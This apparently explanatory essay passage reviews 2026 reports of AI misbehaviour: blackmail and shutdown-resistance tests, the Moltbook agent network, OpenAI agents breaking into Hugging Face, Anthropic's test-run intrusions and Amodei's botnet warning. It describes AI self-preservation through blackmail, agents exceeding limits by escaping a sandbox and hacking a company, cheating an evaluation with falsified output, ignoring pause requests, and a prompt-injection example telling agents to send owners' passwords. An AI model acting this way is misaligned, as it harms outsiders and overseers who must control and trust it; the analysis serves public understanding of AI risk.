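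Some of these perfect scores are more informative than others. Anthropic trained Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios that closely resembled the test. Sonnet 4.5 almost never resorted to blackmail, but in situations very different from its training it misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5, which had not been trained on such scenarios. Kutasov and colleagues add that their tests may miss some harmful behaviour.

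*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models from six developers for such behaviour. In simulated jobs, some models secretly changed work they had objected to, helped a company founder mislead investors, mislabelled transcripts to influence later decisions, or coached people to disclose confidential information. The researchers warn against using the failure rates to rank the models, because they estimated each rate from only 20 runs per model and had deliberately searched for dramatic cases.

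In spring 2026, researchers at the University of California reported tests in which models acted to keep other models from being shut down, which the researchers called "peer preservation" (Fortune, 2026). They suggested that the models might be copying human concern for others, or might have a general aversion to harming other agents.

All of these results come from simulations. In June 2025 Anthropic knew of no comparable behaviour in real use, but by July 2026 Lynch and colleagues could cite a case. A volunteer who helps maintain a widely used software library rejected code that an autonomous agent had submitted. The agent then published a personal attack on him to pressure him to reverse the decision. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 also happened outside a simulation.

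### Three explanations

Kutasov and colleagues think the blackmail came mainly from a gap in training. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of ordinary conversations that didn't involve using tools as an agent. They think the model treated the emails as the beginning of a dramatic story and reverted to what it had learned from the text it was first trained on, which included science fiction about badly behaved AI.

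In a related scenario, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI character had a name other than Claude. Training on invented stories about well-behaved AI reduced misbehaviour, even though the stories were not specifically about blackmail. A larger set of stories, combined with documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. This is strong evidence that stories can change the behaviour, but weaker evidence that stories caused it in the first place, because the new material may simply have taught the model better conduct.

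A second explanation is that developers reward models for finishing tasks, so models learn to get around obstacles, including a shutdown. This fits the o3 result well. When the DeepMind researchers asked for a shutdown only after the last problem, so that it no longer conflicted with finishing the task, the models complied.

Kutasov and colleagues doubt that rewards explain the blackmail, because misbehaviour fell during further training with rewards. But that training rewarded harmless behaviour, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of rewarding finished tasks.

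The third explanation is goal-directed reasoning, in which a model works out that it cannot achieve its goal if it is shut down and so acts to prevent the shutdown. The argument that most goals favour gaining power would predict this, and some of the models' written reasoning follows the pattern closely. A model that reasons this way should not resist a replacement that will pursue the same goal. When the replacement shared the model's priorities, GPT-4.1's blackmail rate fell from 80% to about zero, as this explanation predicts, but Claude Opus 4's fell only from 96% to 86%.

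That comparison changed two things, because the second version also removed the assigned goal. Some models wrote that they could not verify the promise about the replacement, which would give even a goal-directed model a reason to resist. Experiments that changed one thing at a time would separate the explanations better. The table shows what each explanation predicts.

| Change to the test | Continuing a story | Trained to finish tasks | Reasoning from a goal |
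|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the affair and other dramatic details, but keep the same stakes and options | Resistance falls | Little change | Little change |
| Schedule the shutdown for after the task | Little change | Resistance falls | Resistance falls if the goal ends with the task |
| Keep the goal, and prove that the replacement will pursue it | Little change | Little change | Resistance falls |

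These predictions are about what the models do, so researchers can test them without trusting the models' written reasoning. More than one explanation can also be true at once. A model might reason carefully from a goal because the story seems to call for a ruthless machine. Either removing the drama from the story or guaranteeing that the goal will be met would then reduce the model's resistance.

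## Moltbook: a social network of AI agents reported as a plot

Moltbook, unlike the invented companies in the blackmail tests, was real. It was a website where ordinary people's AI agents could write to one another. The entrepreneur Matt Schlicht opened it on 28 January 2026, and within days news sites were reporting that the agents were plotting against humanity.

Moltbook looks like the discussion forum Reddit. Agents post, comment and vote, while people are only supposed to watch. Much of the content was mild. DW described a section for affectionate complaints about owners and a post by an assistant that had automated an Android phone.

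### How an agent came to post

Most of the agents ran on OpenClaw, free software that connects a language model to its owner's computer. An agent usually started posting as follows.

1. The owner set up the agent with a few text files. One, SOUL.md, described its character, and another, MEMORY.md, held a summary of what it had done before.
2. The owner told the agent to join Moltbook and confirmed on X that the agent was theirs.
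3. The agent read the site's own instructions, which suggested subjects such as "share something you helped your human with today".
4. A timer woke the agent, typically every four hours or more. It read recent posts, and the model decided whether to write something.

The owner could also dictate a post at any time. *When Agents Talk* (2026), a study of manipulation on the site, concludes that an agent there works "more like a programmable persona than an independent actor". Cobus Greyling of the software firm Kore.ai went too far in saying that "nothing happens without explicit human direction" (quoted in Schneier, *On Moltbook*, 2026), because nobody has to be present at the fourth step. But an owner who writes a villain's character into SOUL.md will get villainous posts without typing them.

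### The posts and the headlines

The posts that made news were much darker. Futurism reported that agents had discussed an "agent-only language" for talking without human oversight, and that another had urged others to "join the revolution!" The investor Bryan Johnson shared a screenshot of a post titled "AI MANIFESTO: TOTAL PURGE". An account named "evil" wrote that "humans are made of rot and greed". Other agents founded a religion, Crustafarianism, based on crustaceans and the shedding of shells, and its first announcement offered 63 seats for prophets.

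Entrepreneur magazine quoted "evil" in *We Are the New Gods* (Small, 2026), whose headline continues "And They're Plotting Against Humans". The website Supercar Blondie ran *AI bots are plotting 'total human extinction'* (Davidson, 2026), but Davidson soon concedes that the reality is "far less apocalyptic than it sounds". The headline of Live Science's *What is Moltbook?* describes the network as threatening a "total purge" of humanity, then adds that some experts call it a hoax.

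On 3 February, Fortune published *In Moltbook hysteria, former top Facebook researcher sees echoes of 2017 panic* (Kahn, 2026), which criticized the coverage of Moltbook and quoted the Live Science headline without its second half. Three days later, Fortune also published an Associated Press report, *Moltbook, the Reddit for bots, alarms the tech world* (Huamani, 2026), under a different headline in which the agents "plot to overthrow humans".

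Well-known technologists helped the story spread. Elon Musk called the site "the very early stages of the singularity". Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, called it "genuinely the most incredible sci-fi takeoff-adjacent thing I have seen recently" and shared a post asking for private spaces where people could not watch. MIT Technology Review later found that a person pretending to be a bot had written the post, according to Business Today (2026).

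### Who wrote the posts

People could easily pretend to be bots on Moltbook, because it accepted posts through a programming interface from anyone with an account's key. *Hacking Moltbook*, a report by the security company Wiz, found that the site had no way to check whether a model or a person had written a post. Wiz also found that the site's database, which contained every registered agent's key, was open to the internet. Until the site fixed this on 1 February, a stranger could post as any agent or edit its existing posts. Wiz confirmed that such editing was possible by changing a live post.

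The database listed 1.5 million agents but only about 17,000 human owners, an average of 88 agents per owner. That average is a poor guide to the typical owner, because anyone could register thousands of agents with a simple script. Most of the 1.5 million probably never posted. The largest early study of authorship, *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026), found 55,932 active agents in the first fourteen days, less than 4% of the registered total.

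Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that warns about AI risk, traced the three most viral screenshots of agents discussing private communication. Two led to the accounts of people marketing AI messaging apps, and the third showed a post that did not exist. This is the best evidence of who wrote the posts, because it connects particular posts to particular people. But it covers only three screenshots, which he chose because they had gone viral.

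Li, of Tsinghua University's School of Economics and Management in Beijing, tried to measure human influence across the whole site. An agent that wakes on a timer should post at fairly even intervals, while one prompted by a person will post at irregular times. Li calculated each agent's coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the gaps between its posts divided by the average gap. An agent that posts exactly every four hours scores 0. One with gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours has the same average gap but scores about 1.3.

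Li counted scores below 0.5 as autonomous and scores above 1 as human-influenced. Only 9,838 agents had posted often enough to classify. Li classified 15.3% of these as autonomous, 54.8% as human-influenced and 29.9% as somewhere in between. Li then looked for the first agent to post on each of six viral themes, and compared how common each theme was before and after a security shutdown of about 44 hours.

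| Theme | Timing of the first poster | Share of posts before and after the shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Consciousness | Irregular | 10.2%, then 4.0% |
| Crustafarianism | Irregular | 0.51%, then 0.18% |
| Cryptocurrency promotion | Irregular | Fell by a factor of 2.5 |
| Manifestos against humanity | In between | 0.43%, then 0.06% |
| Secret languages | Could not be classified | 0.75%, then 0.48% |
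| The phrase "my human" | Could not be classified | 17.2%, then 4.4% |

Li concludes that the viral stories were "overwhelmingly human-driven", but the data do not support so strong a conclusion. OpenClaw runs on the owner's machine, so an owner who closes a laptop every night creates long gaps in the agent's posting even if the owner writes none of the posts. No theme began with a clearly autonomous agent, but Li could classify only four of the six first posters. If those four had been drawn at random from the classified agents, the chance that none would be autonomous is 0.847⁴, or about 51%.

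The shutdown does not settle the matter either. Every theme became less common afterwards, including "my human", a theme Li attributes to the site's own suggestions. Li also gives two incompatible accounts of which agents returned first after the restart. In one, the irregular agents did, because the regular ones had to wait for their owners to log them in again. In the other, the regular agents did, because they did not need their owners' help.

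Other researchers doubt that anyone can measure authorship from outside. *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026), which collected data on 175,036 agents, could not determine whether any given agent was autonomous, directed by a person or operated by a person. Jamieson O'Reilly, a hacker who had also found the open database, told The Verge that authorship was "close to impossible to measure" (*Humans are infiltrating the social network for AI bots*). People certainly wrote or staged some of the most famous posts, but nobody knows what share of all posts they wrote.

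AI agents did write some of the odder material. In *Autoreflection* (2026), the philosopher Lewis examined a dataset of 290,251 posts and 1.8 million comments from the first twelve days and identified three agents whose timestamps, in her view, rule out a person controlling them. These agents described their own memory files and limits, and used what they wrote to change how they worked. They also borrowed from human culture, for instance adapting the chains of transmission in Islamic scholarship into a method for checking where software came from.

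Ideas seem to have passed between agents too. Astral Codex Ten's *Moltbook* describes an agent that reminded its owner of Islamic prayer times and had adopted the manner of a Muslim jurist. Another agent apparently took up a concept of sincerity from it. But even when no person writes an agent's posts, its owner may still influence them. Lai, Woemmel and colleagues (2026), in *Looking for Something Weird to Happen*, interviewed 11 owners of agents that posted on a regular schedule. All 11 had configured their agents themselves and given them guidance or source material.

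### Why a language model writes about rebellion

Even if no person had touched any of the posts, they would be weak evidence that the agents wanted to overthrow anyone. A language model learns from a huge body of human writing to produce text that fits what came before. On Moltbook, the preceding text described an AI and a forum for AIs with people looking on, and it included a page of other agents' posts. Much of the human writing that fits such a scene is science fiction, and the tone comes from Reddit. A commentator quoted by Michigan Public (2026) said that models "know how to act like a crazy AI on Reddit".

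The agents read each other's posts, so each post about robot consciousness makes another more likely. Willison, who had copied the drone story to his blog in 2023, told the New York Times that the bots "coaxed each other" into talking like machines in a science fiction novel. Anthropic's researchers suspect that something similar led to the blackmail.

The request for private channels has a precedent. In 2017 researchers at Facebook trained chatbots to bargain over books, hats and balls, and the bots drifted into a shorthand that looked like gibberish because it helped them do well in training. Kahn explains that the researchers changed the settings because they wanted bots that could bargain with people, but The Telegraph's headline was "Facebook shuts down robots after they invent their own language". The Moltbook agents were already trained and had no such incentive to develop a shorthand,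 and the text they learned from probably included the 2017 headlines. Dhruv Batra, one of the Facebook researchers, called the result "an echo of an echo of an echo".

A manifesto is weak evidence that the agent posting it is hostile, as a hypothetical calculation shows. Suppose that 1% of a million agents are hostile and that 1 in 100 of those posts a manifesto, while 1 in 200 harmless agents posts one because it suits the setting. Then 100 hostile agents and 4,950 harmless ones would post manifestos, so an agent that posts one would have only about a 2% chance of being hostile. The chance could be even lower, since an agent with a real plan has good reason not to publish it.

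The site as a whole did not look like a conspiracy. *Agents in the Wild* (Zhang, Mei and colleagues, 2026) analysed 137,485 posts from nine days and found 21 times as much pro-human as anti-human sentiment. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (Holtz, 2026) found that 93.5% of comments in the site's first three and a half days received no reply. Agents that rarely answer one another would find it hard to organize an uprising, though OpenAI's agents did coordinate during a company test later that year.

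### Harm without a plot

Some experts think this reassurance misses the point. Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher at the University of Louisville, told Michigan Public that people should think of agents as like animals, because they can make "independent decisions, which you do not anticipate". Kahn dismissed the talk of an uprising, but also wrote that the difference between imitating a plot and carrying one out may become "somewhat moot" once a bot can act on a real computer.

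The strongest reason to take Moltbook seriously is the access its agents have. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenClaw can read and manage its owner's files and connect to messaging apps. Some owners also give it access to their email and bank accounts. Access, one of the four assumptions in a takeover story, was therefore partly true of many agents on the site, though only to their own owners' affairs.

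An attacker could exploit this access through prompt injection, hiding instructions in text that a model will read. Suppose a Moltbook post contains an instruction to send the passwords of each agent's owner to a certain address. A model receives the post and its owner's orders as one stream of text, and may not reliably separate them. An agent with no hostile aim could therefore send the passwords and, if the post also contained an instruction to repeat it, expose other agents to the same attack.

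One analysis cited by Kahn found hidden instructions of this sort in 2.6% of posts. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) cites another, by Manik, which found language urging action in 18.4% of posts, though most of it may have been innocent advice. Text spread easily. Holtz found that 34.1% of messages were exact copies of viral templates, although spam scripts could account for many of them.

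Kahn adds that the agents' underlying models were fixed, so they learned nothing from what they read. But an agent could retain some of what it read, because OpenClaw lets it edit its own memory file. An instruction saved there can still be there the next time the agent runs. Karpathy, who had been very impressed at first, soon called the site "a dumpster fire" and advised people not to run the software on their computers.

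### After the first weeks

Moltbook's operators took the site offline to repair it and cancelled every agent's key, so no agent could post again until somebody logged it back in. In February they added a puzzle that a language model can solve faster than a person. It blocks people who type their answers by hand, but not those who pass the puzzle to a chatbot.

On 10 March, Meta agreed to buy Moltbook, and the site's team joined Meta's Superintelligence Labs, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Acquire Moltbook, Viral Social Network for AI Agents* (2026). OpenAI had already hired Peter Steinberger, who created OpenClaw.

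The site was still running in late 2026, but it gained few new participants after the spring. The October revision of *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (Garcia, 2026) covers more than 4 million posts from about 185,000 active agents. *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* had counted only about 10,000 fewer agents by April. Lai and colleagues followed 30,076 regular posters until mid-June and found that each agent's posts became more repetitive and slightly more like other agents' posts.

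## Computer networks: the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026

The agents on Moltbook wrote about plots but carried none out. In July 2026, hundreds of agents at OpenAI worked together against their instructions and broke into another company, Hugging Face. Much of the press reported this as a rebellion.

### From one intruder to 700

Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. On 16 July it announced in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that "an autonomous AI agent system" had broken into part of its infrastructure. The company did not know whose system it was and had told the police. According to Bailey's *An OpenAI Model Escaped Its Sandbox and Broke Into Another Company* (2026), many experts assumed that a foreign government was testing the company's defences.

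On 21 July OpenAI (2026) said that its own models were responsible. During a test of their hacking ability, agents had left their test environment and entered Hugging Face's systems. Two fuller accounts followed on 26 August, a 37-page technical report from OpenAI and a 91-page analysis from METR and Redwood Research, two research groups that study AI risk, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

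*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack, though the first news stories mostly described a single agent. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary with the same title, attributes roughly 5% of the activity to GPT-5.6 Sol, a model already on sale, and most of the rest to an internal research model.

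The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) gives the correct number of agents but describes the attack as lasting six days, which is about the length of the period the investigators examined. They date the start of the attack to 11 July, and most of the agents had stopped by the next day.

The known damage was small given how deep the intrusion went. Hugging Face found that the intruder had reached some internal datasets and several credentials, but saw no sign of tampering with its public models. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that the agents gained administrator-level control over several groups of servers and obtained "limited private data". They also used four accounts at other online services. Other agents took control of a research cluster at OpenAI. OpenAI said none of this affected its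 customers' data.

### Who noticed

Hugging Face detected the intrusion without OpenAI's help, using AI to sort through its security alerts. When it tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, the work was blocked by their safeguards, which could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face instead used a Chinese model running on its own computers.

According to 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI*, most of the agents stopped at the same time early on 12 July, for reasons nobody has explained, and Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day. Activity inside OpenAI's own systems triggered the company's alarm on 19 July, six days after the attack had ended.

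OpenAI first said that its security team had "discovered this anomalous activity internally", and Fortune reported that OpenAI had detected the attack and alerted Hugging Face. In August OpenAI gave a less flattering account, reported in Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026). It had contacted Hugging Face about some exposed credentials, and only then realized that its test was connected to the break-in. One of its teams had also seen an agent using an unauthorized message board in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not know what this meant.

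### "Rogue", "escaped", "secretly"

OpenAI's July statement calls the event a "security incident" and describes the models as "hyperfocused" on the test. The word "rogue" does not appear in it, yet several news organizations attributed the word to the company:

- Reuters, in a story reprinted as FBC News' *OpenAI AI agent escapes test, hacks Hugging Face platform* (2026), wrote that OpenAI said an agent "went rogue during a security test".
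- Deutsche Welle did the same in its headline and opening sentence (Fatimah, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*).
- Scientific American's *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack* turned the statement into a confession, and added that the agent "ran amok" and "freed itself from confinement".

Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* quotes a similar BBC headline alongside OpenAI's own title, in which the two companies "partner to address security incident". OpenAI's title misleads in the other direction, because readers could not tell from it that one partner had caused the incident.

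Fortune's *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out* (Kahn and Forlini, 2026) is a longer and better headline because it includes the purpose, "in order to cheat on an evaluation", which the other headlines leave out. But "secretly" is not OpenAI's word either.

*The Hugging Face Incident*, a website for general readers, gives the most dramatic version, told as a countdown. According to the site, 1,200 of the agents in the test "broke out", 700 hacked the company, 20 wondered if it was wrong, and 3 considered warning humans, but none did. The site adds that this would have been "multiple felonies" if the agents had been human.

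| Wording | Implied motive | Who seems responsible |
|---|---|---|
| "Went rogue" | The agent turned against its makers | The agent |
| "Escaped", "freed itself" | It wanted its freedom | The agent, and perhaps a careless guard |
| "Secretly" | It meant to deceive people | The agent, with the company as its victim |
| "To cheat on an evaluation" | It was after a better result | The agent, and whoever designed the test |
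| "Multiple felonies" | It knew that it was committing crimes | The agent, as if it were a person |

Experts quoted in Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack*, a more careful article than the magazine's first, disagreed about the word "rogue". Alan Woodward, a professor of cybersecurity, rejected it, saying, "It was asked to do something, and it did it." Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organization Apollo Research, accepted it as a description of behaviour that went far beyond what OpenAI intended, but not as a claim about malice. Hobbhahn's usage is reasonable, though few people who read the word in a headline will make that distinction.

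The word "secretly" was partly right. The agents worked hard to disguise how they had cheated, and about 7% of the transcripts that the investigators studied contained falsified output. But the falsifications were small trials, easy to spot and aimed at the automated program that the agents expected to mark the test. Greenblatt found that the agents "only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans".

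The true numbers could be much higher than the countdown's figures of 20 and 3. Those figures cover only the examples that the website's makers could find in published material, and OpenAI allowed the investigators to print only thirty excerpts of the agents' reasoning word for word. OpenAI's account also quotes agents that refused to take part, including one that called the attack "clearly unethical" and wrote "We won't," but the countdown has no line for them.

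All of these versions make the AI the subject of the sentence. According to Straight Arrow News' *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, media researcher Johannes Klingebiel noticed the same thing in the companies' own announcement, which seemed to blame the model. Willison (2026) wrote instead that "OpenAI accidentally exploited Hugging Face", which describes the same event but leads the reader to ask about the company's precautions. The company's responsibility may also be a legal question. The countdown website cites an argument that OpenAI would be liable if a human employee had done this to cheat on an internal exercise, however carefully it had trained that employee.

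### Were the agents only after a score?

There is strong evidence that the agents were pursuing a test result. The trouble came overwhelmingly from agents that were stuck on tasks in the test, ExploitGym. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of its 898 tasks, and some of those 198 were probably impossible. The unsolved tasks make up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed on their message board.

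Many of these agents had already worked out the answers by cheating. They had read a paper about the test and believed that the marking program would also check how they had got the answers. According to Wijk and colleagues, these agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the marking worked. But OpenAI's version made no such check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

Philip Torr, an AI safety expert at Oxford, told Scientific American that the model "wasn't malicious" and was doing what its training had optimized it to do. His explanation fits the evidence better than any claim that the model rebelled. But some agents noted in their reasoning that Hugging Face was outside their task and that attacking it was "arguably unauthorized", and then continued, so they were not simply doing as they were told.

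OpenAI found that some agents stopped working on their own tasks and collected access and information that might be useful to the group. Some ended their own runs on purpose so that others could learn from the result. At least some of the agents that took such risks thought the marking program would disqualify them anyway, so they had little to lose by what looks like self-sacrifice. Collecting access and information is closer to the resource-seeking that Omohundro predicted.

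### Was poor isolation to blame?

Several security experts held OpenAI responsible. Stephen Casper of Harvard told Scientific American that the test appeared to be "not particularly well sandboxed and not particularly well monitored". Joshua Saxe, who used to work on AI security at Meta, thought the test was normal but the company should probably have cut it off completely from the outside world.

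OpenAI's own findings support them. To measure what the models could do, it had switched off the safeguards that its customers' versions have. It had a system for monitoring models' reasoning but did not run it on this test. OpenAI estimates that its current system would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face. When it later recreated the situation with the instructions and software that surround the public ChatGPT, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100.

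The company reported these figures about its own products, and the outside investigators had agreed not to examine safeguards. The figures are still easier to believe because they are damaging to the company. Poor isolation explains only why the agents could get out. Better isolation would have protected Hugging Face, but the agents would have been just as likely to try.

### Did the agents organize themselves?

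Gizmodo reported that thousands of agents had "spontaneously coordinated" to form a "hierarchical quasi-government". The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel went further and described three successive "AI civilisations". Ann Dooms, a professor at the Brussels university VUB, called his framing anthropomorphic.

There was real organization behind these phrases. One agent sent out hundreds of assignments, and others passed parts of them on. The agents developed conventions for claiming a job, pausing and objecting. In one case, an agent hesitated because the attack would do "unauthorized real infrastructure harm". Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as permission and continued.

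This government worked poorly, however. Agents ignored one another's requests to pause and interfered with one another's work. Some left, and some tried to stop the transfer of private data.

Sceptics also dispute the word "spontaneously". Sharp wrote that the behaviour was "not emergent", meaning that it did not arise by itself, and that the safety groups' reporting was arguably "way too dramatic". OpenAI's explanation largely supports Sharp's first point. The company trains some agents to divide up work and talk to one another, and believes the forbidden communication grew out of this training. During one training run that contributed to the internal model, unauthorized communication and elaborate cheating became more common, and the training rewarded some of the cheating. Cybernetic Forests' *Models Don't Go Rogue* stresses that about 95% of the agents involved came from that one model,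 so the episode is weaker evidence about AI in general than the headlines suggested.

This is a good answer to talk of a civilization, but it is weaker as reassurance. OpenAI intended these agents to work separately, and a trained habit carried over into a setting where the company did not want it. The same thing could happen with other models, because customers want teams of agents and developers will keep training agents to cooperate.

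The details of the investigation may not be fully reliable. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI, which chose the dates they could examine and could remove confidential material. There was too much text to read, so for much of the analysis they relied on AI agents, including GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models under investigation. Platformer quotes their warning that they "cannot rule out" that it lied to them, although they didn't notice it doing so. The broad outline does not depend on that analysis, because Hugging Face reconstructed much of the attack from its own records before it knew who was responsible.

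### Anthropic's incidents

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), which Anthropic published on 30 July, reports that in six of 141,006 test runs a Claude model broke into real systems, affecting three organizations in all. The two organizations that Anthropic had managed to reach had not noticed the break-ins.

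The circumstances were different from OpenAI's. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but they were online because of a misunderstanding with the firm that built the tests. Anthropic therefore judged the incidents to be closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. CyberScoop reported that view in its headline, *Anthropic says its AI accidentally hacked three companies during safety tests*, whereas OpenAI's agents were described as having gone "rogue".

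By September, the word "accidentally" looked too generous. In a longer assessment, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, from January, and withdrew part of its explanation. It wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said it believed. One model, Claude Mythos 5, had repeatedly said it was in a simulation despite plenty of evidence that it was not. When researchers replayed the run with stronger evidence, the model mostly behaved the same way and stopped only when the proof was unambiguous. Anthropic now blamed "biased reasoning" and "recklessness" as well as the faulty set-up.

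Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs of a simulation of the test, and two newer models did so in about 30%. Anthropic found no coordination between agents, no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempt to hide evidence. Models from both Anthropic and OpenAI therefore acted recklessly, but only OpenAI's formed an organized group.

### How close the break-in came to a takeover

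Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, wrote in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that the incident felt to her "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". Platformer quotes the passage. The figure is easy to mistake for a 50% probability. It is also hard to assess, because nobody knows how much of the way remains or whether the rest is harder. The four assumptions give a more definite answer.

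The break-in greatly strengthened the assumption about ability. Colin Shea-Blymyer, a cybersecurity researcher at Georgetown University, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that it showed the highest level of autonomy yet seen in hacking by a language model. It strengthened the assumption about access even more, because OpenAI's agents obtained access that nobody had given them, whereas Knight Capital gave its trading program access to the market and Payne gave his models command of the missiles.

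The break-in showed that agents with a narrow goal can seriously harm outsiders, as the theory predicts. But the agents sought information about a test, and there is no evidence that they sought lasting control over anything.

The assumption that people cannot stop or undo the damage did not hold. Hugging Face removed the intruders and rebuilt the affected machines, and OpenAI ended the test runs and locked away the internal model. The agents depended on a model that OpenAI was running, so the company could switch them off once it knew what they were doing. The event did not test whether people could stop agents that had their own computers or were working to prevent their removal. It is a bad sign that OpenAI took more than a week to find out what its agents had done.

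### The botnet forecast

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, took up that untested case in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay calling for slower AI development. Amodei (2026) wrote that a more capable and similarly misaligned swarm could have done catastrophic damage. He worried that within six to twelve months such a swarm "could be capable of taking over the entire internet" through a lasting botnet, perhaps at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars.

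The headline of Franzen (2026), *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could ‘take over the entire Internet’*, kept the "could" and the range of dates but dropped the "worry". The summary line of Berkowitz (2026), *Anthropic CEO calls for immediate slowdown in AI development*, gave only the earliest date in the range, "as soon as six months from now". Neither included the condition that the agents would have to be as misaligned as OpenAI's were.

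A botnet is a network of computers that somebody has infected with malicious software and controls remotely, usually without the owners' knowledge. The operator can use the machines to send spam, steal passwords or flood a website with so much traffic that it stops working. Conficker infected millions of Windows computers from 2008 onwards, but its makers did surprisingly little with it. The Mirai botnet of 2016 was smaller, with about 600,000 devices at its peak, mostly cameras and home routers. That was a tiny fraction of the devices online, but an attack using Mirai on Dyn, a company that helped browsers find websites, made Twitter, Netflix and many other sites unreachable for much of a day. Emotet, which criminals rented out to other criminals, lasted from 2014 until police in several countries seized its servers in January 2021.

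None of these came near to taking over the internet, but Mirai shows that a botnet can disrupt services without doing so. In Sabin (2026), *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet*, Numa Dhamani of the security company iVerify asked what "take over" would mean in practice. Dhamani thinks controlling most connected machines would be nearly impossible, because the internet consists of so many different networks and technologies. Disrupting services that everyone relies on would be far easier. Rahul Madduluri of the security company Doppel told Sabin that agents would need to compromise only a few widely used software suppliers to have a global effect, and that swarms could already do "many billions in damage".

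Amodei's figure is much larger than that. NotPetya, a destructive program that spread around the world in 2017, is often called the most expensive cyberattack in history, and the White House put its cost at about $10 billion. Damage of $200 billion would be 20 times as much.

For the forecast to come true, agents would have to go beyond what happened in July by spreading from a few companies to a large part of the internet, surviving attempts to remove them, and finding enough computing power to keep running. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security specialists, thinks the need for computing power is a serious obstacle. An ordinary botnet costs almost nothing to run once it exists, whereas a swarm of agents needs a model and powerful computers. A company can cut off a model that it hosts, and attackers who run an open one must pay for the computing. Lee called this "a clear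 leash we've never had on a botnet". The constraint would be weaker if agents wrote ordinary malicious software for hijacked devices such as cameras, which cannot run a leading AI model. Only the agents directing the network would then need powerful machines.

Greg Notch of the security company Expel called the idea "far-fetched" and complained that such predictions skip the steps between concept and reality. That is a fair criticism of Amodei's essay, which moves from the July break-in to the whole internet in one sentence. Sharp adds that Amodei was among the OpenAI researchers who in 2019 thought GPT-2, a text generator that is primitive by today's standards, was too dangerous to release. That false alarm is a reason to trust his later warnings less, although GPT-2 had no ability to break into computer networks.

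This warning has a close deadline, unlike most dated warnings about AI. The essay was published on 12 September 2026, so six to twelve months later means March to September 2027. The warning will still be hard to judge, because Amodei wrote that a swarm "could be capable" of such an attack, and if no attack happened, that would not prove that no swarm was capable of one.

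## The extinction warnings of September 2026

Amodei published his essay during a wave of coverage about human extinction. The wave had begun four days earlier, when Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and explained why on X.

### From a resignation to a "sick conspiracy"

Coxon had spent three years working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text. He did nearly all of that work at OpenAI and moved to Anthropic only in July 2026, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic researcher resigns, warns the AI race could end in human extinction* (2026). On 8 September he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". In a later post he said that AI's own developers sincerely think "it could kill us all by the end of the decade". He thought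 many people at OpenAI had not grasped what was at stake. He thought Anthropic's staff had, but that they felt they must win the race because nobody else would act responsibly.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied within hours that "Jacob is correct here" and put the chance of AI killing all humans at ">10% within the next decade". He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence. TechSpot also reported his view that current models pose little risk. He was worried about a superintelligence that emerges from recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds ever better AI.

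*The AI safety vibe shift* (Newton, 2026) reports that Coxon's first post had 159 million views by 10 September and Hubinger's reply had 41 million. A copy of Coxon's post in *What will actually cause AI to 'kill all humans'* (Geudens, 2026) shows 167 million. X counts a view when a post appears on a user's screen, so one person can account for several views, and the totals don't show how many people saw the posts. An Associated Press article in Fortune, *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), nevertheless said that the posts "reached more than 100 million people overnight".

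The first post doesn't mention extinction either. The post that does mention it had 24.1 million views, about 15% of the first post's total, in the copy that Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) printed on 10 September. Many people therefore probably heard the extinction claim from Hubinger or the press.

Coxon spoke to the Wall Street Journal, and on 9 September the Guardian published an analysis of how seriously to take the warnings. That evening Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI, told the BBC's *Newsnight* that Hubinger's figure was "not unreasonable". Ball's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* recounts that the presenter answered, "Wow. Oh my god". By 12 September the press was also covering the reaction to the warnings. Vox published "The week the AI freakout went mainstream", and the Hindustan Times published *America's great AI freakout has begun* (2026).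 That weekend Coxon told the BBC's Laura Kuenssberg that some colleagues had looked at buying rural property, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026).

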